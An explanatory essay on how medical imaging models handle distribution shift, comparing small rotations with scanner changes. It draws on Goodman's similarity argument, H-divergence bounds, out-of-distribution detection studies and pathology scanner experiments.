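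Every pair of images shares the same number of predicates. Suppose there are only four images: a scan, the same scan turned by 5 degrees, a scan from another manufacturer's machine, and a photograph of a cat. Each predicate corresponds to the group of images it is true of. Each image is either in the group or outside it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible groups, including the empty one. If two particular images are both in the group, only the other two can vary, which leaves 2² = 4 groups. So any two images share exactly 4 of the 16 predicates.

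None of the shared predicates has to be strange:

| Pair | The four predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Original and rotated scan | is an image; shows a chest; did not come from the other machine; shows a chest and did not come from the other machine |
| Original and other machine's scan | is an image; shows a chest; is level; shows a chest and is level |
| Original and cat | is an image; is level; did not come from the other machine; is level and did not come from the other machine |

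With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates out of 2ⁿ. Goodman leaves out the predicate that is true of nothing, so his total for four objects is 15 rather than 16. The physicist Satosi Watanabe called the result the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats the theorem as one case of a wider dependence on language and logic. Another case is Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which fits every emerald seen so far as well as "green" does but leads to different predictions about later ones.

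When people compare images, they give "shows a chest" a lot of weight and "is level" very little, and with those weights the cat is clearly the odd one out. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that there is no odd one out without weights, not that all weights are equally good for a given purpose. Psychologists have since built exact measures of similarity in which the context sets the weights, so Goodman was probably too quick to dismiss similarity as hopelessly vague. But the weights still have to come from somewhere. Radiologists acquired theirs through years of looking at lungs, so they see two machines' scans as alike, but a model that has learned from one manufacturer's scans may have acquired different weights.

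### Discounting the changes that do not matter

Goodman thought that importance varies too much with context to support fixed distinctions. The hospital is better placed than a philosopher who wants a general theory, because it has one model and one question. Its engineers also know of some changes that ought not to matter, and they can build that knowledge into the distance. If G is the set of changes they consider harmless, and d is the RMS difference, the new distance is

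d_G(x, y) = min over g in G of d(g(x), y).

The software tries every harmless change on one image and keeps the smallest difference it finds.

If G contains all sideways moves, the striped image moved by four pixels is at a distance of 0 from the original. The brightened image stays at 0.03 because no sideways move brings it closer. These two images are now in the right order for the model that uses mean brightness. But the image with more contrast also stays at 0.03, even though it is harmless.

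The engineers might also know that machines differ in overall brightness and that radiologists ignore the difference. If they add brightening to G, the brightened image is also at a distance of 0, and the detector passes the one image on which the model changes its answer. So G has to contain only changes that are harmless to this model. The changes radiologists ignore may be a good first guess, but the engineers have to test them on the model.

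They also have to decide where each harmless change stops. If a 5-degree turn is always harmless, then so are 36 in a row, which turn the scan upside down. A limit of, say, 10 degrees avoids this, but the images don't determine what the limit should be. Software that reads digits needs some limit because a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9. Mirror images raise the same difficulty. A model that only detects pneumonia could safely ignore a swap of left and right, but a model that identifies the affected lung could not.

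When G contains small turns and moves, the distance gives mixed results on the six inputs. The scan turned by 5 degrees is close to the original, and the upside-down scan and the cat remain far away. The scan from the other manufacturer's machine is close, because a slight change in grain or brightness is much smaller than the differences between ordinary patients. The ordinary scan that the model misreads is also close.

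The distance an unfamiliar disease adds depends on how much of the image the disease covers. Suppose it appears as a spot 10 pixels wide that is brighter than its surroundings by half the full scale. The spot fills about 79 of the 262,144 pixels and adds an RMS difference of 0.009, less than a third of the effect of brightening the stripes by 5%. The discounted distance is therefore likely to miss the inputs that need a detector, although it identifies the two that a technician would notice immediately.

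### What a class of models can tell apart

We can use the models to determine which differences matter, instead of listing harmless changes by hand. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) does this for whole distributions. It examines when a model trained on one source, such as one group's email, will work on another, such as a new user's.

Let H be a class of models that answer 0 or 1, and let D and D′ be two distributions of inputs. The H-divergence between them is

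d_H(D, D′) = 2 × sup over h in H of |Pr_D[h(x) = 1] − Pr_D′[h(x) = 1]|.

The divergence is based on the largest gap, over all models in H, between how often a model outputs 1 on inputs from D and how often it does on inputs from D′. ("Sup" is the maximum, or the value the gaps approach if there is no maximum.) It ranges from 0 to 2. A difference between D and D′ that doesn't affect the output of any model in H adds nothing to the divergence.

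Let H be all the rules of the form "answer 1 if mean brightness is above t", one for each value of t. Moving the stripes in every image doesn't change its mean brightness, so the divergence is 0. But suppose the scans' mean brightness follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, and a new machine makes every scan 5% brighter. The shares of old and new scans above the threshold differ most when t is about 0.517, which 36.5% of the old scans and 55.9% of the new ones exceed. The divergence is twice this gap of about 0.194, or about 0.39.

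The hospital can estimate the divergence without any diagnoses. It labels the old scans 0 and the new ones 1, then looks for the model in H that best tells them apart. With equal numbers of old and new scans, if that model misclassifies a fraction e of them, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). This is an advantage over measures that allow for every possible difference, which can't be estimated reliably from a finite sample when the distributions may have any shape.

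For large classes of models, finding the best separating model is computationally intractable, so in practice people train an approximate one. Like the statistical tests for a difference between distributions, this method compares batches and cannot score a single scan.

Ben-David and colleagues use a closely related divergence to limit how badly a model can do on the new source. They replace H by HΔH, the set of disagreements between pairs of models in H. For the brightness rules, two thresholds disagree about exactly those scans whose means lie between them. With unlimited data, every model h in H satisfies

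ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ,

where ε_S(h) is its error rate on the old source S and ε_T(h) its error rate on the new source T. The term λ is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single model in H can achieve. If λ is large, no one model in the class works well on both sources, and training on the old one is unlikely to produce a good model for the new one.

In the brightness example, suppose that patients have the disease exactly when the old machine would show a mean above 0.51. A model with that threshold makes no mistakes on the old machine. On the new machine, it wrongly classifies as diseased everyone whose mean on the old machine would have been between about 0.486 and 0.51, which is 19% of patients. Half the divergence is about 0.19, and the smallest total error is about 0.18, from a model whose threshold suits the new machine. The bound on the error rate is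 therefore 0.38, twice the true rate.

A hospital could not compute that 0.38 from unlabelled scans, because λ depends on the diagnoses. Suppose a faulty setting swaps black and white, turning a mean of m into 1 − m. The bell curve is symmetric around 0.5, so the distribution of means stays the same and the divergence is 0. Yet the model is now wrong for 84% of the patients. The bound still holds because λ is also 0.84, but a hospital that relied on these brightness rules could not tell from the unlabelled scans that λ was so high. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that, because they make few assumptions about how the sources are related, they can bound a model's error only relative to the best joint model.

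The bound can also be far too cautious. The divergence reflects the largest gap over the whole class, and the hospital's own model may be one of those that the change barely affects. With finite samples there is a further term,

4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m),

where m is the number of unlabelled scans from each source, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The brightness rules have d = 1. With 10,000 scans from each machine and δ = 0.05, the term adds 0.19 to the bound. For rules that weigh up 100 measurements, d is 101 and the term is about 1.8. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound then rules out nothing. Neural networks are much more flexible still.

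The divergence is useful mainly because it shows that "how different?" can have an exact answer once someone specifies a class of models. A hospital that has already chosen a network might go further and ask which differences that network responds to.

### Red ink and black ink

Distance in a trained network's feature space might measure relevance, but there is reason for doubt. Developers train the network for the task, so the numbers it computes internally should change a lot when something important changes and very little otherwise. However, Li and colleagues object that a network may learn only what separates the familiar classes. There is also experimental evidence on which differences between images affect these distances.

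In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested detectors on photographs that contained ink or charts. In all, they labelled the colours of the foreign objects in 11,355 images from three public collections and compared 40 detection methods on 7 benchmarks.

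One of the methods was the Mahalanobis score, a distance in feature space that accounts for how much the training examples vary in each direction. Its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink looks more like the reddish lesions. Most researchers would expect the opposite, because they assume that an unfamiliar image is harder to detect the more it resembles the training images.

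The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people count the passes between basketball players in white shirts and often fail to see someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the game. Later studies found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are focusing on.

The effect was much stronger for some methods than for others. Anthony and colleagues compared objects similar in colour to the lesions with objects of a dissimilar colour. Methods that use the network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC on the dissimilar objects, while methods based mainly on the network's output or the layer just before it lost 1.5. The second group can still be worse at detection. On colour charts similar to the lesions, the softmax score, which uses the output, had an AUROC of 0.57, against 0.97 for the Mahalanobis score, which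 uses internal features. Only one of the 40 methods showed no loss on any of the three skin benchmarks, and it relies on redrawing the image rather than on the classifier.

The ink result rests on few photographs. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists 22 images with only red ink, compared with 839 with only black and 1,481 with only purple. The significance test compares red ink with green ink, which also had 22 images, over 25 trained networks and gives a p-value of about 3 in a million. This is good evidence that the gap persists across retrained networks, but much weaker evidence that another 22 photographs of red ink would give the same result.

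To check that colour itself was responsible, Anthony and colleagues turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion, while keeping the texture. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.96 on the lesion-coloured charts and 0.94 on the black ones. So colour has an effect when the rest of the photograph stays the same. The gap is small, though, and the large gap had appeared with ink, which they did not recolour.

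An experiment on chest X-rays is more convincing because it changes what the network learns. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright in these images. They then added small squares, covering 1% of the image, and varied their brightness. Detection was better for bright squares, and the AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% from the brightest to the darkest. Next they darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks. Detection was then better for dark squares, and the AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest to the brightest. The detector's measure of how unfamiliar a square is therefore depends partly on the organ the network has learned to examine.

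The proposed explanation relies on the fact that the Mahalanobis score divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance of the training examples in that direction. Suppose the training examples have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. An object that moves the features 10 units along the first direction adds (10/10)² = 1 to the squared score. An object that moves them only 3 units along the second adds (3/1)² = 9, which is nine times as much.

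Giving less weight to changes that are common among familiar images is usually sensible, since such changes are weak evidence of anything odd. It fails if an unfamiliar object moves the features in a direction where familiar images already vary a lot. To test whether ink colour does this, Anthony and colleagues split the feature space into independent directions and measured how well each one separated similar from dissimilar colours. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, and much of the pattern remains unexplained.

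They then used the colour charts to find the five directions that responded most to colour, and removed them. When they tested the result on ink, the gap between colours shrank for several methods, but not all. This repair requires examples of the unfamiliar objects, or at least of objects whose colours vary in the same way. Here too, someone has to decide that colour is the difference to adjust for.

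Even dividing colours into similar and dissimilar required a distance and a threshold. Anthony and colleagues used the straight-line distance between average red, green and blue values, because networks receive colours in that form, and set a different threshold for each benchmark. In a test on photographs of metal nuts, blue ink was 40.9 units from the average colour of a nut, black ink was 45.1 units away, and the threshold was 42. The supplement labels blue as the similar colour in one place and black in another. This benchmark has only eight images of each colour, so it adds little evidence.

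Each layer of the network also has its own feature space, and the researchers tried the Mahalanobis score at 66 points in one network. Red ink was easier to detect at most of them, but the supplement shows a layer where the effect disappears. The reported AUROC for each kind of object comes from the setting that worked best on it, whereas a hospital would have to choose a layer before it knew what would appear in its images.

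The missed objects do harm the classifier's performance. Purple ink lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with the Mahalanobis score's AUROC.

The developers had also shaped these feature spaces before any detector used them. During training they rotated the photographs at random by up to 45 degrees and flipped, cropped and distorted them, which encourages a network to ignore such changes. They left out changes of colour because they wanted to study colour. When they later trained networks with random variation in brightness, contrast and saturation, the gap between red ink and the other colours narrowed for some detectors and widened for others. Strong variation also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

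## How a change of scanner differs from a small rotation

Anthony and colleagues could train their networks on rotated photographs because software can rotate any picture by any angle. A hospital about to install another manufacturer's CT scanner has no software that converts its old scans into the kind the new machine will produce. Rotation and a change of scanner both alter the image without changing the patient, but they differ in how much anyone can learn about them beforehand and in what else tends to change at the same time.

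### Between the patient and the image

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort shifts by their causes, using three variables. Z is the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly. X is the image, an imperfect measurement of the anatomy, and Y is the answer the model should give. When Y is a diagnosis, the disease alters the anatomy and the anatomy affects the image, so the causal chain is Y → Z → X. A shift can start at any point in this chain.

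| Name | What changes | Example for the pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | P(Y), how common the disease is | a winter with more pneumonia |
| Manifestation shift | P(Z given Y), how the disease affects the body | a new virus that damages other parts of the lung |
| Acquisition shift | P(X given Z), how the anatomy becomes an image | another manufacturer's machine |

Researchers usually classify a change of scanner as covariate shift, in which the right answer for a given image stays the same. Castro and colleagues instead match covariate shift to a change in the population, and they match acquisition shift, which includes a change of scanner, to what machine-learning researchers call domain shift. The distinction can matter because identical images from two scanners can have different right answers. Suppose again that patients have the disease when the old machine would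 show a mean brightness above 0.51, and that the new machine makes every scan 5% brighter. An image with a mean of 0.52 indicates disease if it came from the old machine. If it came from the new one, the old machine would have shown 0.495, and the patient is healthy. CT manufacturers limit this problem by calibrating their machines so that water and air always get the same values, but no calibration covers every difference between machines.

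A small rotation enters the causal chain at the same point as a change of scanner. A patient who lies slightly crooked has the same lungs, and only the way they are imaged has changed. *RadEdit* (2023), a study that uses edited images to test medical models, lists patient positioning among the things that acquisition shift affects, along with resolution, contrast and markings on the image. So the causal account explains what the two shifts have in common, but a hospital cannot use it to justify tolerating one and flagging the other.

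### One angle, or an unknown process

A rotation has an exact formula. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, write it for a pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image. After a turn by an angle θ, the pixel is at

(u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ).

At 5 degrees, a point 100 pixels to the right of the centre moves to (99.6, 8.7). The angle is the only unknown, and anyone who knows it can turn the image back. Doing so blurs the image slightly a second time and doesn't recover what left the frame. For a square image, that is about 4% of the area, all of it in the corners, which are usually black on a chest CT. Castro and colleagues describe spatial alignment as a typical step in preparing medical images, so a hospital may already be removing small rotations without thinking of them as a shift.

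There is usually no such formula for two scanners, and manufacturers do not publish every step that turns the measurements into an image. Even someone who knows the steps can't undo some of them. If a machine replaced each pixel with the average of eight neighbours in a row, stripes that repeat every eight pixels would become uniform grey, and no later processing could distinguish that image from one that was grey to begin with. A new machine can also record more detail than the old one, but the model may still do worse because it learned from images without that detail.

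A rotation can be tested in advance because a formula describes it. A hospital with 2,000 labelled scans can rotate each one by every whole number of degrees from −10 to 10 and see where the model's answer changes. That gives 42,000 tests without scanning any new patients, and each rotated scan keeps the original's diagnosis.

The equivalent for scanners would be to image the same patients on every machine, which for CT would expose them to extra radiation. *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) calls training a model on such images unrealistic and simulates the differences between machines instead. Simulation is useful, but it covers only the differences that the engineers thought of.

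### What rotation does to a network

Rotation can be a serious problem even though we can test for it. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, on small photographs of ten kinds of object, and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They rotated each test image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Then they tried 31 evenly spaced angles and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle.

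| Test images | Accuracy without rotation | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Small photographs | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |

The last column matters to someone who expects an attacker. Patients don't choose angles to cause errors, so the random column is closer to a hospital's situation, though it includes rotations much larger than 5 degrees. The angles at which a network fails do not form one continuous range, so a network can be right at 4 degrees, wrong at 6 and right again at 8. A hospital that tests only the largest angle it expects may therefore miss failures at smaller ones.

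Training changes these numbers a good deal. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and sideways shifts during training, accuracy on randomly turned small photographs rose from 75.4% to 91.1%. On ImageNet it rose only from 67.9% to 69.3%, and accuracy on untouched photographs fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. The network now did better on rotated photographs than on untouched ones, perhaps because it had seen so few untouched ones. A method that needed more computation worked better. At each step, the software tried ten altered versions of an image and trained on the one with the highest penalty. That network scored 76.1% on untouched photographs and 73.7% on randomly turned ones.

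Training a network to withstand small changes in pixel values did not help with rotation. Its accuracy at the worst angle on the small photographs was 21.0%, compared with 24.7% for ordinary training. Rotating an image also leaves empty corners, which software has to fill. Networks trained with black corners lost accuracy when the corners held a mirrored copy of the image, and vice versa.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six networks on even smaller changes, moving or resizing each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel. In some tests, the network's top answer changed almost 30% of the time. The rates were highest when the researchers shrank the photographs and placed them on a larger black background. With ordinary crops, which are more like those used in training, the rate was between 5%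 and 14% for five of the networks.

They gave two reasons why a small shift can change a network's result. First, many networks discard values, for instance by keeping every second one, so a small feature may fall on a position that the network keeps or on one that it drops. In one network, these steps together kept one position in 60 along each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the result unchanged. Second, training on shifted images teaches a network to ignore shifts only in images that resemble the training set.

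This second finding is a problem for a hospital with a new scanner. Its engineers may have rotated thousands of old scans and found that the model's answers didn't change, but that may not hold for scans from the new machine. Neither the old scans nor a few straight new ones would test how the model handles a patient lying slightly crooked in the new machine.

Larger networks have reduced the problem without removing it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. A random one-pixel shift left its label for an ImageNet photograph unchanged 97.6% of the time. Its internal features were less stable. Shifman and Weiss used them to find the most similar photograph among about 1,300 of the same class, and for 38% of the test photographs, at least one one-pixel shift changed the match. A detector that measures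 distance in feature space could in principle react to such shifts even when the label stays the same. How strongly it would react is unclear, because even a small change in the features can change the match when two candidates are almost equally close.

Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. The software scores every possible crop of the image by a fixed rule and passes only the top-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, the same part of the scene usually scores highest again, so the network receives the same pixels as before. For DINOv2, this reduced the 38% to about 5% but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

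The newest studies of rotation mostly test whether a model can tell that an image has been turned. *RotBench* (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, to choose among four orientations. The model was right for 99% of upright images and 5% of upside-down ones. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 such models on objects seen in two positions. The strongest models almost always noticed that an object had turned, but even their rough estimates of how far were close to chance accuracy. When asked for an exact angle, each model answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time.

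A pneumonia model could fail all these tests and still detect pneumonia just as well, because the diagnosis does not depend on which way up the lungs are. The results matter for tasks in which the angle is part of the answer.

### When turning the image should change the answer

The formula for a rotation determines how the pixels change, but how the answer should change depends on the task. Castro and colleagues distinguish tasks that call for invariance, where the answer should stay the same, from tasks that call for equivariance, where it should change along with the image. Outlining a tumour calls for equivariance, because if the scan turns by 5 degrees, the correct outline turns by 5 degrees too.

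Rotating an image changes some measured angles but not others. Doctors measure the curve of a spine as the angle between two vertebrae, and rotating the whole image doesn't change that angle. But if they measure the tilt of a pelvis against the horizontal edge of the image, a 5-degree rotation that few people would notice creates a false finding by making a level pelvis appear tilted by 5 degrees.

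With text, a half turn can replace one valid answer with another. A 6 becomes a 9, and lower-case "mod" becomes "pow". *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked two models to read a string as it would appear after a half turn. Neither got more than about 2% right with any of five versions of the question, one of which explained the rule.

A half turn of a CT slice swaps left with right and front with back, so the spine appears at the top and reveals the error. A mirror image swaps only left and right, so it looks like a scan of someone whose organs are reversed, a condition that a small number of people have. Software can undo the mirroring perfectly, but sometimes nobody can tell from the pixels that the image was mirrored.

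### Errors that come together

Rotation varies from patient to patient, because some lie crooked and others lie straight, but a new scanner changes every scan it makes. If that change causes errors in the model's output, they may well all be in the same direction.

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial model on three years of images from a regional screening service in the United Kingdom, covering about 56,000 women. With the threshold set beforehand, the model would have recalled 48% of the women for further examination, whereas the service recalled 5%. A threshold chosen for the site lowered the model's rate to 13%. The model's recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, and the researchers had to set a separate threshold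 for each software version.

The recall rate can triple without the model losing its ability to find cancer. Suppose the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve and 5% of them score above the threshold for recall. Adding 0.6 standard deviations to every woman's score raises that share to about 15%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so a new threshold is enough to fix the problem. Rotations are unlikely to shift every score equally, because they vary from patient to patient and may raise some scores and lower others.

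Other scanner changes cause more errors. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, built a system with two stages. One network converts a three-dimensional scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The recommendation was wrong for 5.5% of patients scanned on the original type of device and 46.6% of those scanned on a second type. The researchers then retrained only the first network, using 152 scans from the second type of device, and the error rate on that device fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients.

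The repair fits the causal account well. A new device changes how anatomy becomes an image, and the first network infers the anatomy from that image. The relation between anatomy and diagnosis had not changed, so the second network could stay as it was. Most medical networks are not divided this way, so their developers may have to retrain the entire network.

Errors with a common cause are more dangerous than scattered ones, since a hospital can accumulate hundreds before anyone sees a pattern. They are also easier to fix once someone does, because a single correction covers every patient. Flagging scans one at a time makes little sense for these errors, and checking the whole site would work better.

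### A scanner comes with a hospital

Software that rotates training images picks the angle without regard to the patient, but hospitals don't assign patients to scanners that way. In one example from Castro and colleagues, researchers train a model to outline brain tumours on images from a powerful research scanner, mostly of older patients, and a clinic then uses the model with an ordinary scanner. The images differ in quality, which is called acquisition shift. The patients also differ in age, and therefore in brain size and in how common each type of tumour is. If the model does badly at the clinic, we can't tell from its results there which change was responsible.

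A model can also learn to use the connection between hospital and disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. A network could identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without considering their lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.86 for distinguishing patients with pneumonia from those without it. A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both sources reached 0.93 on new images from the same sources and 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana.

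A model can reasonably use the hospital as a clue. If a faint shadow doubles the odds of pneumonia, a Mount Sinai patient with that shadow has about a 51% chance of having the disease, and an NIH patient has about a 2% chance. A doctor who knew both hospitals would make the same adjustment. The clue becomes misleading when it no longer tracks how common the disease is, for instance if Mount Sinai moves one of its machines to a clinic for routine check-ups. The images would still look like those from a hospital where pneumonia is common, so the model could overestimate the risk for every healthy person who came in. A detector that compared these images with the training set might not flag them.

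Rotation can also become a clue. If very ill patients are unable to lie straight, a crooked scan is weak evidence of serious illness, and a network could learn to use it. Developers can break this link by rotating every training scan by a random angle. To break the link between scanner and disease, they would need scans of similar patients from each machine.

### The same slides on different scanners

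Pathologists can separate the effect of the scanner from differences between patients more easily than radiologists can, because a slide, a thin slice of stained tissue on glass, can go through any number of scanners unharmed. This makes the comparisons unusually clean, but the results may not transfer to CT because slide scanners differ mostly in the colours they produce.

*Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance* (Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on 582 slide images to find prostate cancer. Its AUROC was 0.98 in cross-validation on those slides and 0.83 on 50 slides from one of two outside test sets. When the researchers rescanned these 50 slides on the type of scanner used for the training slides, the AUROC rose to 0.88. By this estimate, the scanner accounted for a third of the loss and other differences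 between hospitals accounted for the rest. In the other test set, of 85 slides, rescanning changed the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91. Both changes are within the margin of error, so the scanner's true share could be larger or close to zero.

The same researchers trained another network to redraw the outside slides in the style of the training slides. This raised the AUROC to 0.98 and 0.97, more than rescanning had, which suggests that much of the remaining gap came from staining or another aspect of the slides' appearance. Redrawing is the nearest thing to an inverse formula for a scanner, but it produces a plausible image in the old style, which may differ from the one the old scanner would have made.

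Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much scanners matter. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026) trained networks to grade how abnormal the cell nuclei looked in breast cancer slides. They trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from that scanner and a second one, which had digitised the same tissue. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On the second scanner, the score of the best network using colour fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe abnormality.

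*Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's outlines of tumours with a pathologist's. It measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area where two outlines overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. On one group of bowel cancer slides, the average score ranged from 82.9% to 84.6% across five scanners. For comparison, two pathologists' outlines of a set of breast cancers averaged 77% against each other.

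The two projects differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Srisermphoak and colleagues had about 300 training images, all from one scanner, and even on images from that scanner their network had a poor average F1 of 0.53 over the three grades. They also deliberately left colour changes out of training to see how sensitive the networks were without them. Skrede and colleagues trained on 20,270 slide images from two scanners. Their lowest score came from a scanner not used in training, but it was less than two points below their highest. Outlining a tumour may also depend less on fine colour than grading nuclei does.

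In the first study, converting the images to grey made a large difference. A network called Swin-B had an average F1 of 0.40 on the first scanner and 0.17 on the second with colour images, and 0.49 and 0.39 with grey ones. The researchers used their own conversion method, which was the best of several they tried, so these results probably make it look better than it is. But the scanners, slides and network were the same in both comparisons.

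Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, compared several models on the same slides. They took eight cases of each of 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour and lookalike, scanned the slides on three machines, and trained a separate classifier on each machine's images. They tested the classifiers on 280 slides scanned on one of the three machines. Most of the classifiers used features from foundation models, large networks that other groups had trained on big collections of slides. Accuracy stayed high with two of these, TITAN and UNI-v2, whichever scanner had supplied the training images, but it dropped noticeably with three others and with an older type of network when the training and test scanners differed. The slides and scanners were the same for every model, so the difference must lie in the models.

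Chai and colleagues also plotted the features that TITAN and UNI-v2 compute. Slides grouped by diagnosis in both plots. In the UNI-v2 plot, each diagnosis also split into three clusters, one for each scanner, although UNI-v2 was one of the models whose accuracy held up. A detector based on distance in that feature space might flag every slide from a new scanner even while the classifier still gave the right answers.

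The best comparable evidence from radiology is *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI* (2023). Hindsholm, Andersen and colleagues trained a model to outline the damage from multiple sclerosis in brain images from seven scanners by three manufacturers. They retrained the model seven times, each time leaving out one scanner and testing on patients scanned on it, and found no significant loss of performance in any case.

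This is encouraging, but the test was less demanding than it sounds. Four of the scanners came from one manufacturer and two from another, so in six of the seven runs the model had trained on another machine from the test scanner's manufacturer. All the patients attended one clinic. Each scanner had 15 test patients, and Dice scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the researchers treated the two sets of 15 scores as independent, they would usually have missed a real drop in Dice of less than about 0.08. Pairing the scores by patient would have made the comparison more sensitive.

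Other differences may matter more than the scanner. The model that Skrede and colleagues built lost less than two points across five scanners, yet it found no tumour in 108 of 332 slides of early bladder cancer. All the slides contained tumour and had been scanned on one of the scanners used in training. Surgeons remove these tumours in small fragments, and the model's final processing step discarded the weak signals that small fragments produce.

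### What a better model would change

These studies make it possible to separate what is true of rotations and scanners in general from what was true of a particular network.

| Question | Rotation by 5 degrees | Another manufacturer's scanner | Could a different model change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know how the image changes? | yes, by a formula with one angle | only in part | no |
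| Can software undo it? | almost completely | sometimes not at all | no |
| Can developers test it on old scans? | yes | only by simulation | no |
| Which scans does it affect? | each at its own angle | every scan from the machine | no |
| Does it come with other patients? | seldom, and random turns break the link | often | no, but a model may or may not use the link |
| Can a person see it? | barely | sometimes | no |
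| Does it lead to wrong answers? | depends on the task and training | depends on the task and training | yes |

The fourth row describes the images, not the errors. A new scanner changes all its images at once, but the errors occur together only if the model is sensitive to the change.

How easily people can see a change in an image is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Azulay and Weiss changed many of the models' answers by shifting images by one pixel, which was invisible. Slide scanners produce obvious colour differences, but these had little effect on some models.

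The last row shows that a rotation can do more harm than a change of scanner, which undermines the usual reason for worrying more about the scanner. An ImageNet network from 2017 lost eight points of accuracy when its images were randomly rotated, while a pathology model from 2026 lost less than two when the scanner changed. If a hospital bought a model with similar weaknesses, patients lying at an angle would be a bigger risk than a new machine. The hospital could discover the rotation problem in an afternoon with the scans it already has. To rule out a scanner problem, it would need scans from the new machine, with diagnoses, from the patients who will use it.

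## New appearance and new content

Collecting diagnosed scans from every new machine takes time, and many researchers think a detector should not react to a new machine at all. They propose that a system should flag new content (semantic shift) and tolerate new appearance (covariate shift). It would send a scan showing an unfamiliar disease to a doctor and process a slightly grainier scan as usual.

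### The case for the rule

Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that a model should cope with a different camera or with compression artifacts, but that an unfamiliar kind of object should raise a flag.

When an input has new content, none of the answers the model can give is right. Suppose a model sorts chest scans into "pneumonia", "cancer" and "healthy", and the hospital gives it a scan of a collapsed lung. All three answers are wrong, and more training on the same three answers would not help. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about unknown classes, which a model cannot be robust to because no known label is correct. A grainy scan of a lung with pneumonia does have a right answer, and a better model would give it. If the hospital flags every grainy scan, its radiologists have to review scans that the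 developers should have built the model to handle.

Ahmed and Courville add that wanting a model to be less certain about a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting amounts to wanting a biased model. A pneumonia model that becomes less certain because the patient is lying on a new type of table has learned to rely on features of the table that it should ignore.

### The task decides what counts as content

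Applying the rule requires saying what the model is for. In one of Ahmed and Courville's examples, a photograph shows a kitchen with a bed in the middle. A system that classifies rooms should flag the photograph as unusual, while one that recognises objects should just recognise the bed. Similarly, a pacemaker on a chest scan is irrelevant to a pneumonia model but is content for a model that lists implanted devices. Goodman made much the same demand when he asked people to name the respect in which two things are similar.

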